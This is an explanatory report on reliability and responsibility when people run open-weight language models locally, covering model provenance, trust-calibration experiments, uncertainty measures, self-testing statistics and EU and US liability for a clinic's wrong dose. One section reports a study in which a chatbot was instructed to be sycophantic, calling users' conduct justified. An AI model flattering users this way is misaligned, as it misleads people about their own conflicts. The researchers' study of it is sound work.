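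In a smaller check within the study, closer to what a local user needs, experts examined the evidence about source models in 200 cases. The evidence was enough to identify the source model's family in 158 cases (79%), but one main source model in only 56 (28%). Lu and colleagues used this check to decide how cautious their labels should be, so the percentages are not estimates for all derived models.

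The short name "deepseek-r1" correctly identifies a family of models, but that family includes models built on both Llama and Qwen. Research on an 8-billion-parameter R1 model could be about either one, so a user needs the full name to know whether it applies to their copy.

Precision labels can also be ambiguous. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Site problem for ollama pull*, someone pointed out that one repository held several revisions of a model, two of which were labeled Q8_0. A person who asked for the Q8_0 build could not be sure which revision they would get.

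Chae and colleagues describe a related gap in disclosure. Developers often train a model on text or ratings from another model, but they rarely report this in a standard way. A user may see which weights a model started from without learning which model's answers it was trained to imitate. DeepSeek's name for the small R1 model is unusually informative because it includes both the teacher and the base.

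### Missing, or in the wrong place

Some of these gaps arise because nobody has produced the information, and others because the information exists but isn't where the user makes a decision.

| What the user needs to know | Where it is | When they need it |
|---|---|---|
| The short R1 name fetches an 8-billion-parameter model | Ollama's page for R1 | Before typing the command |
| The context length in use | The output of "ollama ps" | Before pasting a long document |
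| Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen | A separate document that Qwen's cards don't mention | While reading the card |
| The chart is for the full-sized R1 | The text beside the chart | Before choosing a smaller model |
| How often this build is wrong about blood tests | Usually nowhere | Before acting on an answer |

Application makers could fix most of the first four problems with little work. Ollama already stores the architecture, size and precision of the model it fetches, so it could print them when the download starts. LM Studio could replace the chart with one for the models it offers on that page.

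The last row requires tests, and the results would hold only for the build, template and settings tested. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that covers a model's ancestry, the influences on its training and the results of practical safety tests. The card would make pages easier to compare, but a developer can't report results for builds that other people make later.

The people who make or distribute those builds could report general accuracy. A catalogue could show scores like Kurt's beside the download buttons for its most popular models. A user choosing between a 3-bit and a 4-bit build would then see how much less accurate the smaller one is. At present they see the file's size and whether it fits in memory.

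## What helps users match their trust to a model's reliability?

Links to accurate sources help people reject wrong answers, at least in experiments. General warnings lower trust slightly but may not change what people do, and explanations make people accept more answers, both right and wrong. People who run their own models can also test their copy on questions whose answers they can check.

All the experiments with users relied on hosted models or prepared answers. The evidence on token probabilities and error guarantees comes mostly from running open-weight models without involving users. Only one source here is by someone who ran models for their own work.

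### Warnings

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat each person's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner throughout the conversation that stated that the chatbot was AI, warned that it might agree with people even when they were wrong, or gave that warning and added that such agreement harms relationships and well-being.

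The table gives the effect of each banner compared with no label, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | AI notice | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

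These effects are small. A randomly chosen person who saw the sycophancy warning would have about a 53% chance of reporting less trust in the chatbot's performance than a randomly chosen person who saw no label, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any outcome measured.

None of the changes in the last two rows was statistically significant, so the warnings did not reliably weaken the chatbot's influence. They may still have weakened it a little. The 95% interval for people's belief that they were in the right extended to −0.19 for one warning and −0.20 for the other, and both are larger reductions than the 0.15 the team had set in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about.

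Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that this notice has the same weakness, but they didn't test it. A warning about factual errors might work better, because people can look up a potassium range more easily than they can check whether they treated a friend fairly.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 tasks, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine. They then repeated their tasks with follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. In 47 repeated tasks, three wrong answers became right. People's confidence rose in 19 tasks and fell in eight, so questioning the model raised confidence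 more often than it corrected a wrong answer.

In the main experiment, 308 participants each answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They had help from an imaginary model that was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The table shows the percentage of participants who agreed with the model.

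| What came with the answer | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, while sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, probably because the team had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

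The best presentation depends on how accurate the model is. If the model is right with probability *a*, and people agree with right answers at rate *r* and wrong answers at rate *w*, the share of questions they get right is

$$a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

With these figures, sources alone give the best result only when the model is less than about 57% accurate. For a model that is 90% accurate, people would get 69% right with sources alone, 72% with an explanation alone and 74% with both. This assumes people would treat a better model the same way, which they might not.

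Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any of the links. When the model was wrong, participants got 37% of the questions right if they opened a link and 24% if they didn't. Some of that difference may be due to other differences between people who check links and people who don't.

These links were also real and mostly accurate. Biswas and Lin cite research in which citations raised trust even when they supported the answer poorly. This is a serious problem for people who run a local model without a search tool, because the model can write a convincing reference to something that doesn't exist.

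Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the model answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People agreed with the answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. With only three self-contradicting explanations, differences between the questions could account for the gap.

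Clarifying questions may make it harder for users to match their trust to a model's reliability. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a car. Those who first answered two questions from the assistant about their preferences were more satisfied with its advice, spent less time reviewing it and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it did not meet one of their stated requirements. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher.

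Telling a local model to ask about kidney disease before it interprets a potassium reading could therefore make the user less likely to check its advice. Factual errors are already hard to notice. In a pilot for the same study, six of 21 people noticed advice that broke a requirement, and only one noticed a statement that contradicted its source.

### Expressing uncertainty

People respond strongly to how a model words its confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% that began "I'm completely sure it's". Such wording helps only if it matches the model's reliability.

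Steyvers and colleagues tested explanations that opened by expressing low, medium or high confidence. When the opening matched the probability the model had assigned to its answer, people judged the model's accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Separate confidence labels had much less effect in the largest experiment. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. On average, people rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 when the chatbot expressed high confidence and 3.62, still well above the midpoint, when it expressed low confidence.

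Eight interviews by the same team suggest one reason, which is that people interpret confidence scores differently. Some took a confidence of 85% to mean that the answer had an 85% chance of being right. Others thought that 85% of the answer was right, or that the answer was an 85% match to its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

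### What local applications could adopt

Application makers could build all of these remedies into local software, though each has a cost.

| Remedy | What the application needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Warning banner | A line of text | Little effect on what people do |
| Source passages beside claims | A search tool or the user's own documents | Web searches send the question off the machine |
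| Comparison of repeated answers | Several runs of the model | Slow, and misses errors the model repeats |
| Wording matched to confidence | Token probabilities, checked on that build | Needs a new check when the setup changes |
| Asking for the user's answer first | A change to the interface | Takes effort |

Showing users source passages is the best-supported method. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred an excerpt tied to a particular claim because it saved them from searching a whole page. A local application could take excerpts from a medical reference stored on the same computer, which would keep a question about a blood test private. The user would still have to judge whether the reference was current and whether the excerpt supported the answer.

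The last remedy is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice. In their review of earlier work, Biswas and Lin describe cognitive forcing as a possible way to reduce overreliance, though it requires more effort. Someone who installed a model to save time may turn this feature off.

### What token probabilities reveal

Engines such as llama.cpp and vLLM can report the probability the model gave to each token, which is how likely that piece of text was to come next. This probability is related to whether a statement is true, but it doesn't measure that.

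A word can get a low probability because other words would express the same answer. If a model could equally well call a potassium reading "high", "raised" or "elevated", each word might get about a third of the probability, even though the model always gives the same verdict. A widespread misconception can get a high probability because the training text repeated it often.

Turning token probabilities into a score for a whole word also requires a choice. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), Villavicencio, Pan and Wang averaged the logarithms of the probabilities of a word's *m* pieces and calculated

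$$u = 1 - \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln p_i\right)$$

If a word has three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their geometric mean gives an uncertainty of 29%. Multiplying them instead gives the whole word a probability of 36%, or an uncertainty of 64%. An uncertainty percentage therefore means little unless the user knows how the application calculated it.

In one experiment, 192 people saw eight difficult medical questions with prepared answers, half of which were wrong. People who saw uncertain words highlighted in red agreed with the model 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for people who saw no uncertainty information. They were no more accurate, at 64.8% against 65.7%. Perhaps they took the unmarked words as confirmed, but the experiment doesn't establish why they agreed more.

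One group saw a diagram that gave an uncertainty score for each step in the argument. They opened fewer links and made fewer web searches than people without the diagram, and were no more accurate. Detailed uncertainty information can therefore become a substitute for checking.

Software can search for errors using the probabilities a model assigns to the words in its answer. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) describes a detector that looks for the least probable stretch of an answer. In one answer, it picked out the words "opposed Indian" in an unsupported claim that France had opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War. But it rated another answer as one of the least risky in the test, even though human reviewers had marked a paragraph of instructions for baking hard-boiled eggs as unsupported. A user would have had to check those instructions against another source.

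Comparing several answers to the same question also misses errors that the model repeats every time. *SpanUQ* (2026) reports a human check of 2,000 passages written by Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. The software rated 291 passages as highly uncertain, and about 226 of them (77.7%) were wrong. It missed about 147 wrong passages among the rest (8.6%), because the model had repeated the same false claim in every answer.

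A more direct approach is to make the model choose between answers. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D. For short answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". A local user with some programming skill can do both, but must then check how often answers with a given score, such as 80%, are right.

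### A guarantee that depends on the settings

Conformal prediction turns such scores into a list of possible answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The user first runs the model on *n* questions with known answers. For each question, one common version records a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means the model did badly. The user then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

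$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where *α* is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 questions and an error rate of 10%, *k* is 90. If the 90th score is 0.75, the list for a new question includes every option with a probability of at least 25%.

This works because a new question of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so its score has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th. The new scores must come from the same process as the old ones. The model doesn't need to be accurate or well calibrated, although a poor model will produce long, unhelpful lists.

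Changing the temperature breaks that condition. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% at a temperature of 1. With a cut-off of 25%, the list contains the first two. At a temperature of 0.5, the same model gives them about 68.5%, 24.7%, 6.2% and 0.7%, so the list no longer contains the second option, even if it is the right answer.

In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) ran eight small open-weight models at three precisions and four temperatures to measure how much lists of possible answers suffer when they are calibrated on different settings from those in use. On a set of hard exam questions, with the models running at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5, lists calibrated on the same settings contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. Lists calibrated on other settings contained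 it 63.9% of the time on average, and 50.8% in the worst case. The weights and questions were the same throughout, and nothing in the lists would have alerted a user to the drop.

The loss was smaller on other tests, such as common-sense questions, where the average fell from 91.2% to 82.7%. These averages combine changes in precision with changes in temperature, so they don't measure how much harm a new quantized build would do by itself.

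One solution is to recalibrate after every change. Another is to calculate a cut-off for every setting and use the most cautious one, which restored the 90% rate in nearly all cases but made the lists longer. The study covers only questions with a fixed set of possible answers, not free-form answers such as an explanation of a blood test.

### A test with 60 questions

A simpler method is to count how often the model is right. People adjust their trust when they learn this, but they overreact to single cases. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, learning whether the one answer they had seen was right affected people's trust far more than any label did. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. One answer is very little evidence of a model's accuracy, so a useful test needs many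 answers.

Suppose someone uses a local model to answer questions about their company's contracts. They collect 60 questions from past work, write down the correct answers, and predict how many the model will get right. They then run the questions with their usual prompt and settings. The model gets 51 right, or 85%.

To see how far chance could have affected that result, they can calculate a Wilson interval. It contains every true accuracy for which a score of 85% would not be surprising, and its limits are

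$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is 0.85, *n* is 60, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, which gives 0.829 ± 0.090, or about 74% to 92%. The simpler margin of error used for the forum member's benchmark works badly near 0% and 100%. If the model had answered all 60 questions correctly, that margin would be zero, implying that the model could never fail. The Wilson interval would run from 94% to 100%.

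The user can now compare the interval with their prediction. If they expected 57 right answers (95%), they trusted the model too much for this kind of work. If they expected 48 (80%), this test is no reason to change their mind.

Next, they might want to know whether the hosted version is better. They give it the same 60 questions.

| | Hosted right | Hosted wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Local right | 49 | 2 |
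| Local wrong | 9 | 0 |

The hosted version got 58 right, seven more than the local copy. The 49 questions that both got right don't help to separate them, so McNemar's test uses only the 11 on which they differed. If the two were equally good, each of those 11 would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2, in either direction, is

$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{11}{0}+\binom{11}{1}+\binom{11}{2}}{2^{11}} = 2 \times \frac{1+11+55}{2048} \approx 0.065$$

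The result is inconclusive at the usual threshold of 0.05. It doesn't show that the two are equally good, and the hosted version is still probably the better choice. A single extra question could have made the result significant, since a split of 10 to 2 would have given 0.039. With 120 questions and the same proportions, the split would be 18 to 4 and *p* about 0.004.

How the user runs the test matters as much as the arithmetic. They should mark the answers without knowing which version wrote them, since people may favour the model they chose. The questions should resemble future work, because the user would learn little about other clauses from 60 variations on one contract clause. The user may also need to run the hosted version several times, since its answers can vary. If the contracts are confidential, they need to replace the questions with invented versions before sending anything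 to a vendor.

### Recording the whole setup

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jain, 2026) describes four months of trying to get open-weight models to do coding work on a laptop and rented servers. Jain came to treat success or failure as a property of a particular combination of model revision, quantization, engine build, template, output parser, context settings, and the application sending the requests.

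A model's name alone isn't enough to predict its reliability. In Jain's first study, Claude Opus 5.5 gave programming tasks to a 3-bit build of Qwen3-Coder running in llama.cpp, and 26 of 30 trials succeeded. In a later study, a 4-bit build of Qwen3-Coder running in MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips, succeeded in none of 45. The tasks and rules also changed, so this doesn't show that the build or the engine caused the failures. Someone who had recorded only "Qwen3-Coder, 87%" from the first study would have greatly overestimated how well the model would do in the second.

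Part of the second result came from how Jain's software marked the code. It rejected any code that changed the name of a function's input, even by removing an underscore. It rejected 23 of the 45 attempts for that reason alone, and 12 of those worked when Jain later ran them. A record therefore needs to include the marking rules as well as the settings.

Software between the user and the model can also alter prompts. In the first study, one component cut off messages longer than 1,800 characters. Of 41 prompts that Jain reconstructed, two had lost about 220 characters from the end, and both came from failed trials. Two cases could be a coincidence, but a user who saw only the failures would have blamed the model.

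This account comes from one person's private records, and AI helped write the tasks and hidden tests, but the practical advice is still sound. For the contract test, the user could keep a short file with the model's hash, the engine version, the template, the system prompt, the temperature and context length, the date, and the 60 questions with their answers. If the setup changes, the old score is only a guess at how well the model will now do.

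### Who can afford to test

At five minutes per question, writing, running and marking 60 questions takes five hours. Repeating the test takes less time because the questions already exist. At a temperature of zero, many answers may be identical after an update, and the user needs to mark only those that changed. An application could automate most of this by storing the questions, running them after each update and displaying the differences, though the user would still have to supply the correct answers.

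Spending five hours on the test is reasonable for someone who will use a model on contracts every day for a year, but makes little sense for someone with one question. Splitting the test by type of work makes each result less precise. If the model gets 17 out of 20 questions right, which is again 85%, the interval runs from 64% to 95%. Rare but serious mistakes are even harder to measure, since a perfect score on 60 questions is compatible with an error rate of up to 6%.

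Testing is also easiest for experts, who need it least. A lawyer can mark 60 answers about contracts, but the person with the blood test probably can't write 60 medical questions and mark the answers reliably. They could use published questions, but those may have been in the model's training data, and a good average score wouldn't show whether this particular answer was right. Comparing the potassium reading with the normal range printed on the laboratory's report, and calling the clinic if it falls outside, is quicker and safer.

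## Who is responsible when a local copy behaves differently from the hosted version?

When a clinic's own copy of a model gives harmful advice, the clinic is usually the easiest party to hold responsible, because it chose the software and owes its patients a duty of care. For software that reaches the EU market from 9 December 2026, EU rules may also let an injured patient claim against the companies that supplied it, even if their licences disclaim liability. Volunteers who give models away are mostly exempt from them, so the clinic may be the only party the patient can sue.

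No court appears to have decided such a case. The evidence comes from laws, licences, and interviews with people who build, buy or use AI systems, mostly at work. None of it comes from a study of self-hosting users.

### A wrong dose

Suppose a small clinic tries a company's hosted chatbot for a month. The chatbot's system prompt instructs the model to add a warning whenever someone asks about a high-risk medicine, and the staff get used to seeing it. The clinic then decides to keep patients' details on its own computer, so the manager installs a free desktop application and picks the build the application's catalogue recommends for the machine. This build is a 3-bit copy of the company's open-weight model, made by a volunteer.

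A nurse asks a local model how much methotrexate a patient with arthritis should take. The right dose for this patient is 15 milligrams once a week, and taking the drug daily by mistake can be fatal. The model's answer is 15 milligrams once a day, with no warning, and the nurse copies it into the patient's instructions.

This error was more dangerous because the staff had used the hosted chatbot for a month. They had learned to expect warnings with risky answers, so an answer without one looked safe.

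| Party | What they could have known | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | People would compress the model and run it without the hosted prompt | Trained the warning into the weights, or published the prompt |
| Maker of the build | Small models can lose accuracy at 3 bits | Tested the build, or stated that nobody had |
| Application maker | Which template, settings and prompt the clinic would get | Supplied a safer default prompt, or shown test scores beside the recommendation |
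| Clinic | Staff would ask about doses | Tested the copy, or required staff to check every dose in a drug reference |
| Nurse | A drug reference would give the dose | Looked it up |

The developer didn't know the clinic existed, the volunteer had never seen the hosted prompt, and the clinic didn't know what 3-bit rounding does to a model.

The dose was wrong and the warning was missing, and the effects of these two failures multiply. Suppose the original model gets 1% of dosing questions wrong and the 3-bit build gets 3%. Suppose also that the model attaches a warning to 80% of its wrong answers with the hosted prompt and 20% without it. These invented rates give the following number of wrong answers without a warning per 10,000 questions.

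| | With the hosted prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 20 | 80 |
| 3-bit build | 60 | 240 |

Moving from the hosted version to the clinic's copy adds 220 dangerous answers. Dropping the prompt alone would have added 60, and compressing the model alone would have added 40. The other 120 occur only because both changes were made, so we can't divide responsibility for them between the volunteer who compressed the model and whoever left out the prompt from the figures alone.

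### What licences and developers leave to the clinic

The MIT licence provides software "as is", without any warranty, and rules out claims against its authors. Section 7 of the Apache License 2.0 also disclaims warranties and makes users responsible for deciding whether their use is appropriate. Section 8 excludes liability for damages unless the law requires otherwise, as it may for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. Section 9 allows anyone who passes the software on to offer their own warranty and charge for it. A company could therefore sell the clinic a build with a warranty, but a volunteer is unlikely to offer one. These terms apply between the supplier and the clinic, and the patient never agreed to them.

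Developers also warn that the weights are only part of a safe system. OpenAI advises adding "extra safeguards" around gpt-oss, Meta describes its Llama 4 models as "not designed to be deployed in isolation", and IBM urges people who use its Granite 4.0 models to do "proper safety testing and tuning" for their own tasks. A clinic that has read such a statement can't claim that it expected a finished medical product. But the statements don't list the prompts and filters that the hosted version uses, so the clinic wouldn't know what to rebuild.

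Some developers publish an acceptable use policy, a list of uses they forbid. Chae and colleagues found one in 21.2% of their 500 model cards. They argue that permissive licences such as Apache and MIT, which covered 61.4% of the models, undercut these policies. Section 2 of Apache grants broad rights to use the model, and the conditions in Section 4 for passing it on don't include obeying a use policy. A policy published beside the licence may therefore forbid uses that the licence already permits.

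Suppose the clinic's model is from Alibaba's Qwen family. Alibaba's usage policy covers high-risk uses, but neither the model cards nor the licence terms mention the policy. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, as Chae and colleagues point out, and the clinic wouldn't have seen even a link. Alibaba also has no practical way to find out what the clinic asks the model. Even the licence may be weaker than it seems, because Apache is mainly a copyright licence and no court has settled whether copyright protects model weights.

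Chae and colleagues' argument is sound overall, but they seem to misread one section of the Apache licence. They cite section 9 as removing the need for users to accept the licence, but that section concerns the extra warranties described above. A developer could solve part of the problem by requiring people to accept a policy before they download. That would bind the volunteer, but if the volunteer then shared the file under Apache alone, the clinic would still not have accepted any terms.

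Chae and colleagues propose a rewritten Apache licence with the use policy attached. This would strengthen the developer's position against the clinic but do little for the patient. Under Llama's policy, for example, a clinic that breached the terms would lose its licence, but the file on its computer would keep working. Chae and colleagues also propose a safety card, which could do more to prevent the error. Developers would state on the card whether they tested the model on medical harm, and anyone who redistributes a modified model would have to replace the original safety results with new ones.

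A restrictive licence could also cost the developer something under EU law, which gives lighter duties only to models with a truly free licence.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates companies that supply AI but doesn't provide for compensation. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a language model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, which is typical for a model with about a billion parameters. Most models that people run at home are at least that large.

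The provider of such a model must prepare technical documentation for the authorities and explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

Developers of free and open-source models can be exempt from three of these duties, namely providing both kinds of documentation and appointing a representative. To qualify, they must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, not charge for it, and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models above 10²⁵ operations. The developer of the clinic's model may therefore have no duty to tell the application maker about the model's limits, although that duty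 could have helped most here.

The volunteer almost certainly has no duties as a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, someone who modifies another party's model becomes the provider only after a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk" (quoted by PYMNTS). The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If nobody knows the original figure, the test uses a third of a general threshold instead, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*.

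Quantization comes nowhere near this. For a method such as GPTQ, running a million tokens of sample text through a model with 8 billion parameters takes roughly

$$2 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{6} = 1.6 \times 10^{16}$$

operations. A third of 10²³ is about two million times as many. Compute measures the effort that went into a change and says nothing about the damage. A careless 2-bit build could ruin a model's medical answers at almost no cost, and the volunteer would still not be its provider. A court could see this differently, since the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

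The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and developers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems, which can include medical software, won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

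### The new Product Liability Directive

The patient would seek compensation from a supplier under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). It imposes liability without fault, so the patient must prove a defect, an injury and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

The Directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. As first published, it covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026". The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, dated 7 May 2026, changed this to "after 8 December 2026". Without the correction, neither the old rules nor the new ones would have covered a product released on 9 December 2026.

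If the developer first released the clinic's model in 2025, the 1985 directive still governs that release. Lawmakers replaced that directive partly because it was unclear how its definition of a product applied to new technology. A version of the application that reaches the market after the new rules take effect could come under them, even though the model inside it doesn't.

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, software is a product whether it runs on a person's own device or in the cloud, and lawmakers name AI systems as an example. Information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice applied that distinction to an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader was injured, but the court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product. If a model gave a patient the wrong dose, its developer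 could argue that the dose was also just information. The patient would reply that the defect lies in the software that generated it, which seems the better reading for a complete AI system. That argument is harder to make about a file of weights alone, which does nothing until an engine loads it.

The Directive excludes free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This should protect an unpaid volunteer, but it may not protect the developer, because giving a product away can still be commercial. Lawmakers give the example of goods handed out in a sponsorship campaign, which is similar to a company releasing free weights to attract customers to its paid services. They also describe free software as having openly shared source code, so the exemption may not cover the many open-weight developers who keep their training code private.

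**Is the application maker responsible for the model?** A company that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, even when its original author isn't. Making a connection possible or recommending certain brands isn't enough to make a company liable. But a television maker that presents its set as including a video application is liable for that application, even if the customer has to download it from another company. The clinic's application falls somewhere between these examples. Listing thousands of files in a catalogue resembles recommending brands, while providing a default model resembles the television maker's case.

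Under the Directive, a copy is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, given how the supplier presents it and how people can be expected to use it. A product isn't defective just because a better one exists, so the patient can't win just by showing that the hosted version would have added a warning. The comparison could still help by showing that a warning was possible. A supplier also can't make an unsafe product safe by adding a notice that it may make mistakes.

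The developer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release, for example by showing that the original weights don't produce the same error. A manufacturer loses this defence for software still within its control, which includes software it can update. A company can update its hosted chatbot but not the copies of its weights that people have downloaded, so it may carry less responsibility for a local copy than for its own chatbot.

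Someone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. The change must both alter the product's performance in a way the original maker hadn't foreseen and increase the risk. A company that sells 3-bit builds might meet that test, although developers know that people compress their models. The clinic could face the same question if it had compressed the model itself, because the definition of a manufacturer includes someone who makes a product for their own use.

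Several rules favour the patient. If more than one supplier is liable, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them, so nobody has to divide the 120 errors before the patient gets paid. The nurse's failure to check the dose doesn't reduce what a supplier owes. The "as is" clauses don't protect suppliers against the patient's claim, because no contract can limit liability towards the injured person. When a case is too technical to prove in the ordinary way, a court must presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows it is likely.

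Other rules may leave the patient with nobody to claim from. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can turn to its importer or EU representative, but a free download may have neither, and the AI Act exempts many open-weight developers from appointing a representative. A site that hosts other people's files is liable only in narrow circumstances, such as when it presents a product as its own and then fails to identify the supplier within a month. The patient also needs evidence, but the file, template and settings are on the clinic's computer, and the answer may be impossible to reproduce if the clinic has since updated the application.

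A claim against the clinic for carelessness falls under national law instead. The EU planned a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are split over reviving the idea. One Green MEP who supports it said that we never call a phone charger innovative if it explodes in someone's house.

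### The United States

The United States has no national counterpart to the Directive, and state law mostly governs liability for defective products. California's transparency law for large AI developers, in force since 1 January 2026, concerns catastrophic risks. Chae and colleagues note that it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which excludes most open-weight models.

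American courts also distinguish products from information. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product after two people who relied on it became critically ill. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. On that reasoning, the missing warning at the clinic looks like a design problem, while the wrong dose looks more like content. An "as is" clause can remove implied warranties between a supplier and its customer, but it generally doesn't prevent an injured outsider from suing for negligence.

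The patient's simplest claim would be negligence against the clinic. A well-known American test, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, treats it as negligent to skip a precaution when its cost *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

$$B < P\,L$$

This is essentially the rule for deciding whether to check an answer, except that the loss falls on somebody else. In the invented figures, 2.4% of the clinic's dosing answers are wrong and carry no warning. Suppose one in 20 of those would injure a patient, at a cost of $100,000. The expected loss from an unchecked answer is 0.024 × 0.05 × $100,000 = $120, whereas looking up a dose takes perhaps $2 of a nurse's time. Even with the hosted version, which gives 20 dangerous answers in 10,000, the expected loss would be $10, so the clinic should have required the check in either case.

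### The same file at home

If the patient had run the same build at home and asked about their own prescription, there would be no clinic to sue. They could still claim for an injury against a commercial supplier under the Directive, but a court could reduce the compensation if their own carelessness contributed. They would also have chosen the file, changed the settings and ignored the leaflet that came with the medicine.

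The EU's AI Act places no duties on people who run a model for personal, non-professional purposes, because it doesn't count them as deployers. A business that uses a model at work can have duties under the Act, and it can't claim compensation under the EU's Product Liability Directive, because only individuals can. The Directive also excludes property used only for work, data used for work and purely financial losses, so a lawyer who loses a client over a local model's bad contract advice can't use it to recover the lost income.

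An employer usually has to pay for mistakes that staff make in the course of their work, so the patient would normally sue the clinic rather than the nurse. The nurse might still lose their job or face a professional regulator.

### "Someone else's problem"

People in the AI industry describe the same confusion about who is supposed to check what. For *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 71 people, nearly all from 12 organisations that build language models or use them for work such as customer support. The supply chains in the study involved more than five organisations and at least 20 people, too many for anyone to judge every link.

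One product manager at a company that supplies models described a belief that a risk is "someone else's problem down the line", so nobody deals with it. Another employee said customers in early trials were supposed to explain the system's limits to their testers, but admitted that the supplier had no time to make sure they did. Some customers also didn't realize that parts of a system kept changing, so they didn't adjust their trust after an update.

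Each party could easily have relied on another to make the model safe. The developer expects whoever deploys the model to add safeguards, the volunteer expects the developer's test results to still apply, and the clinic assumes that a recommended file has been tested.

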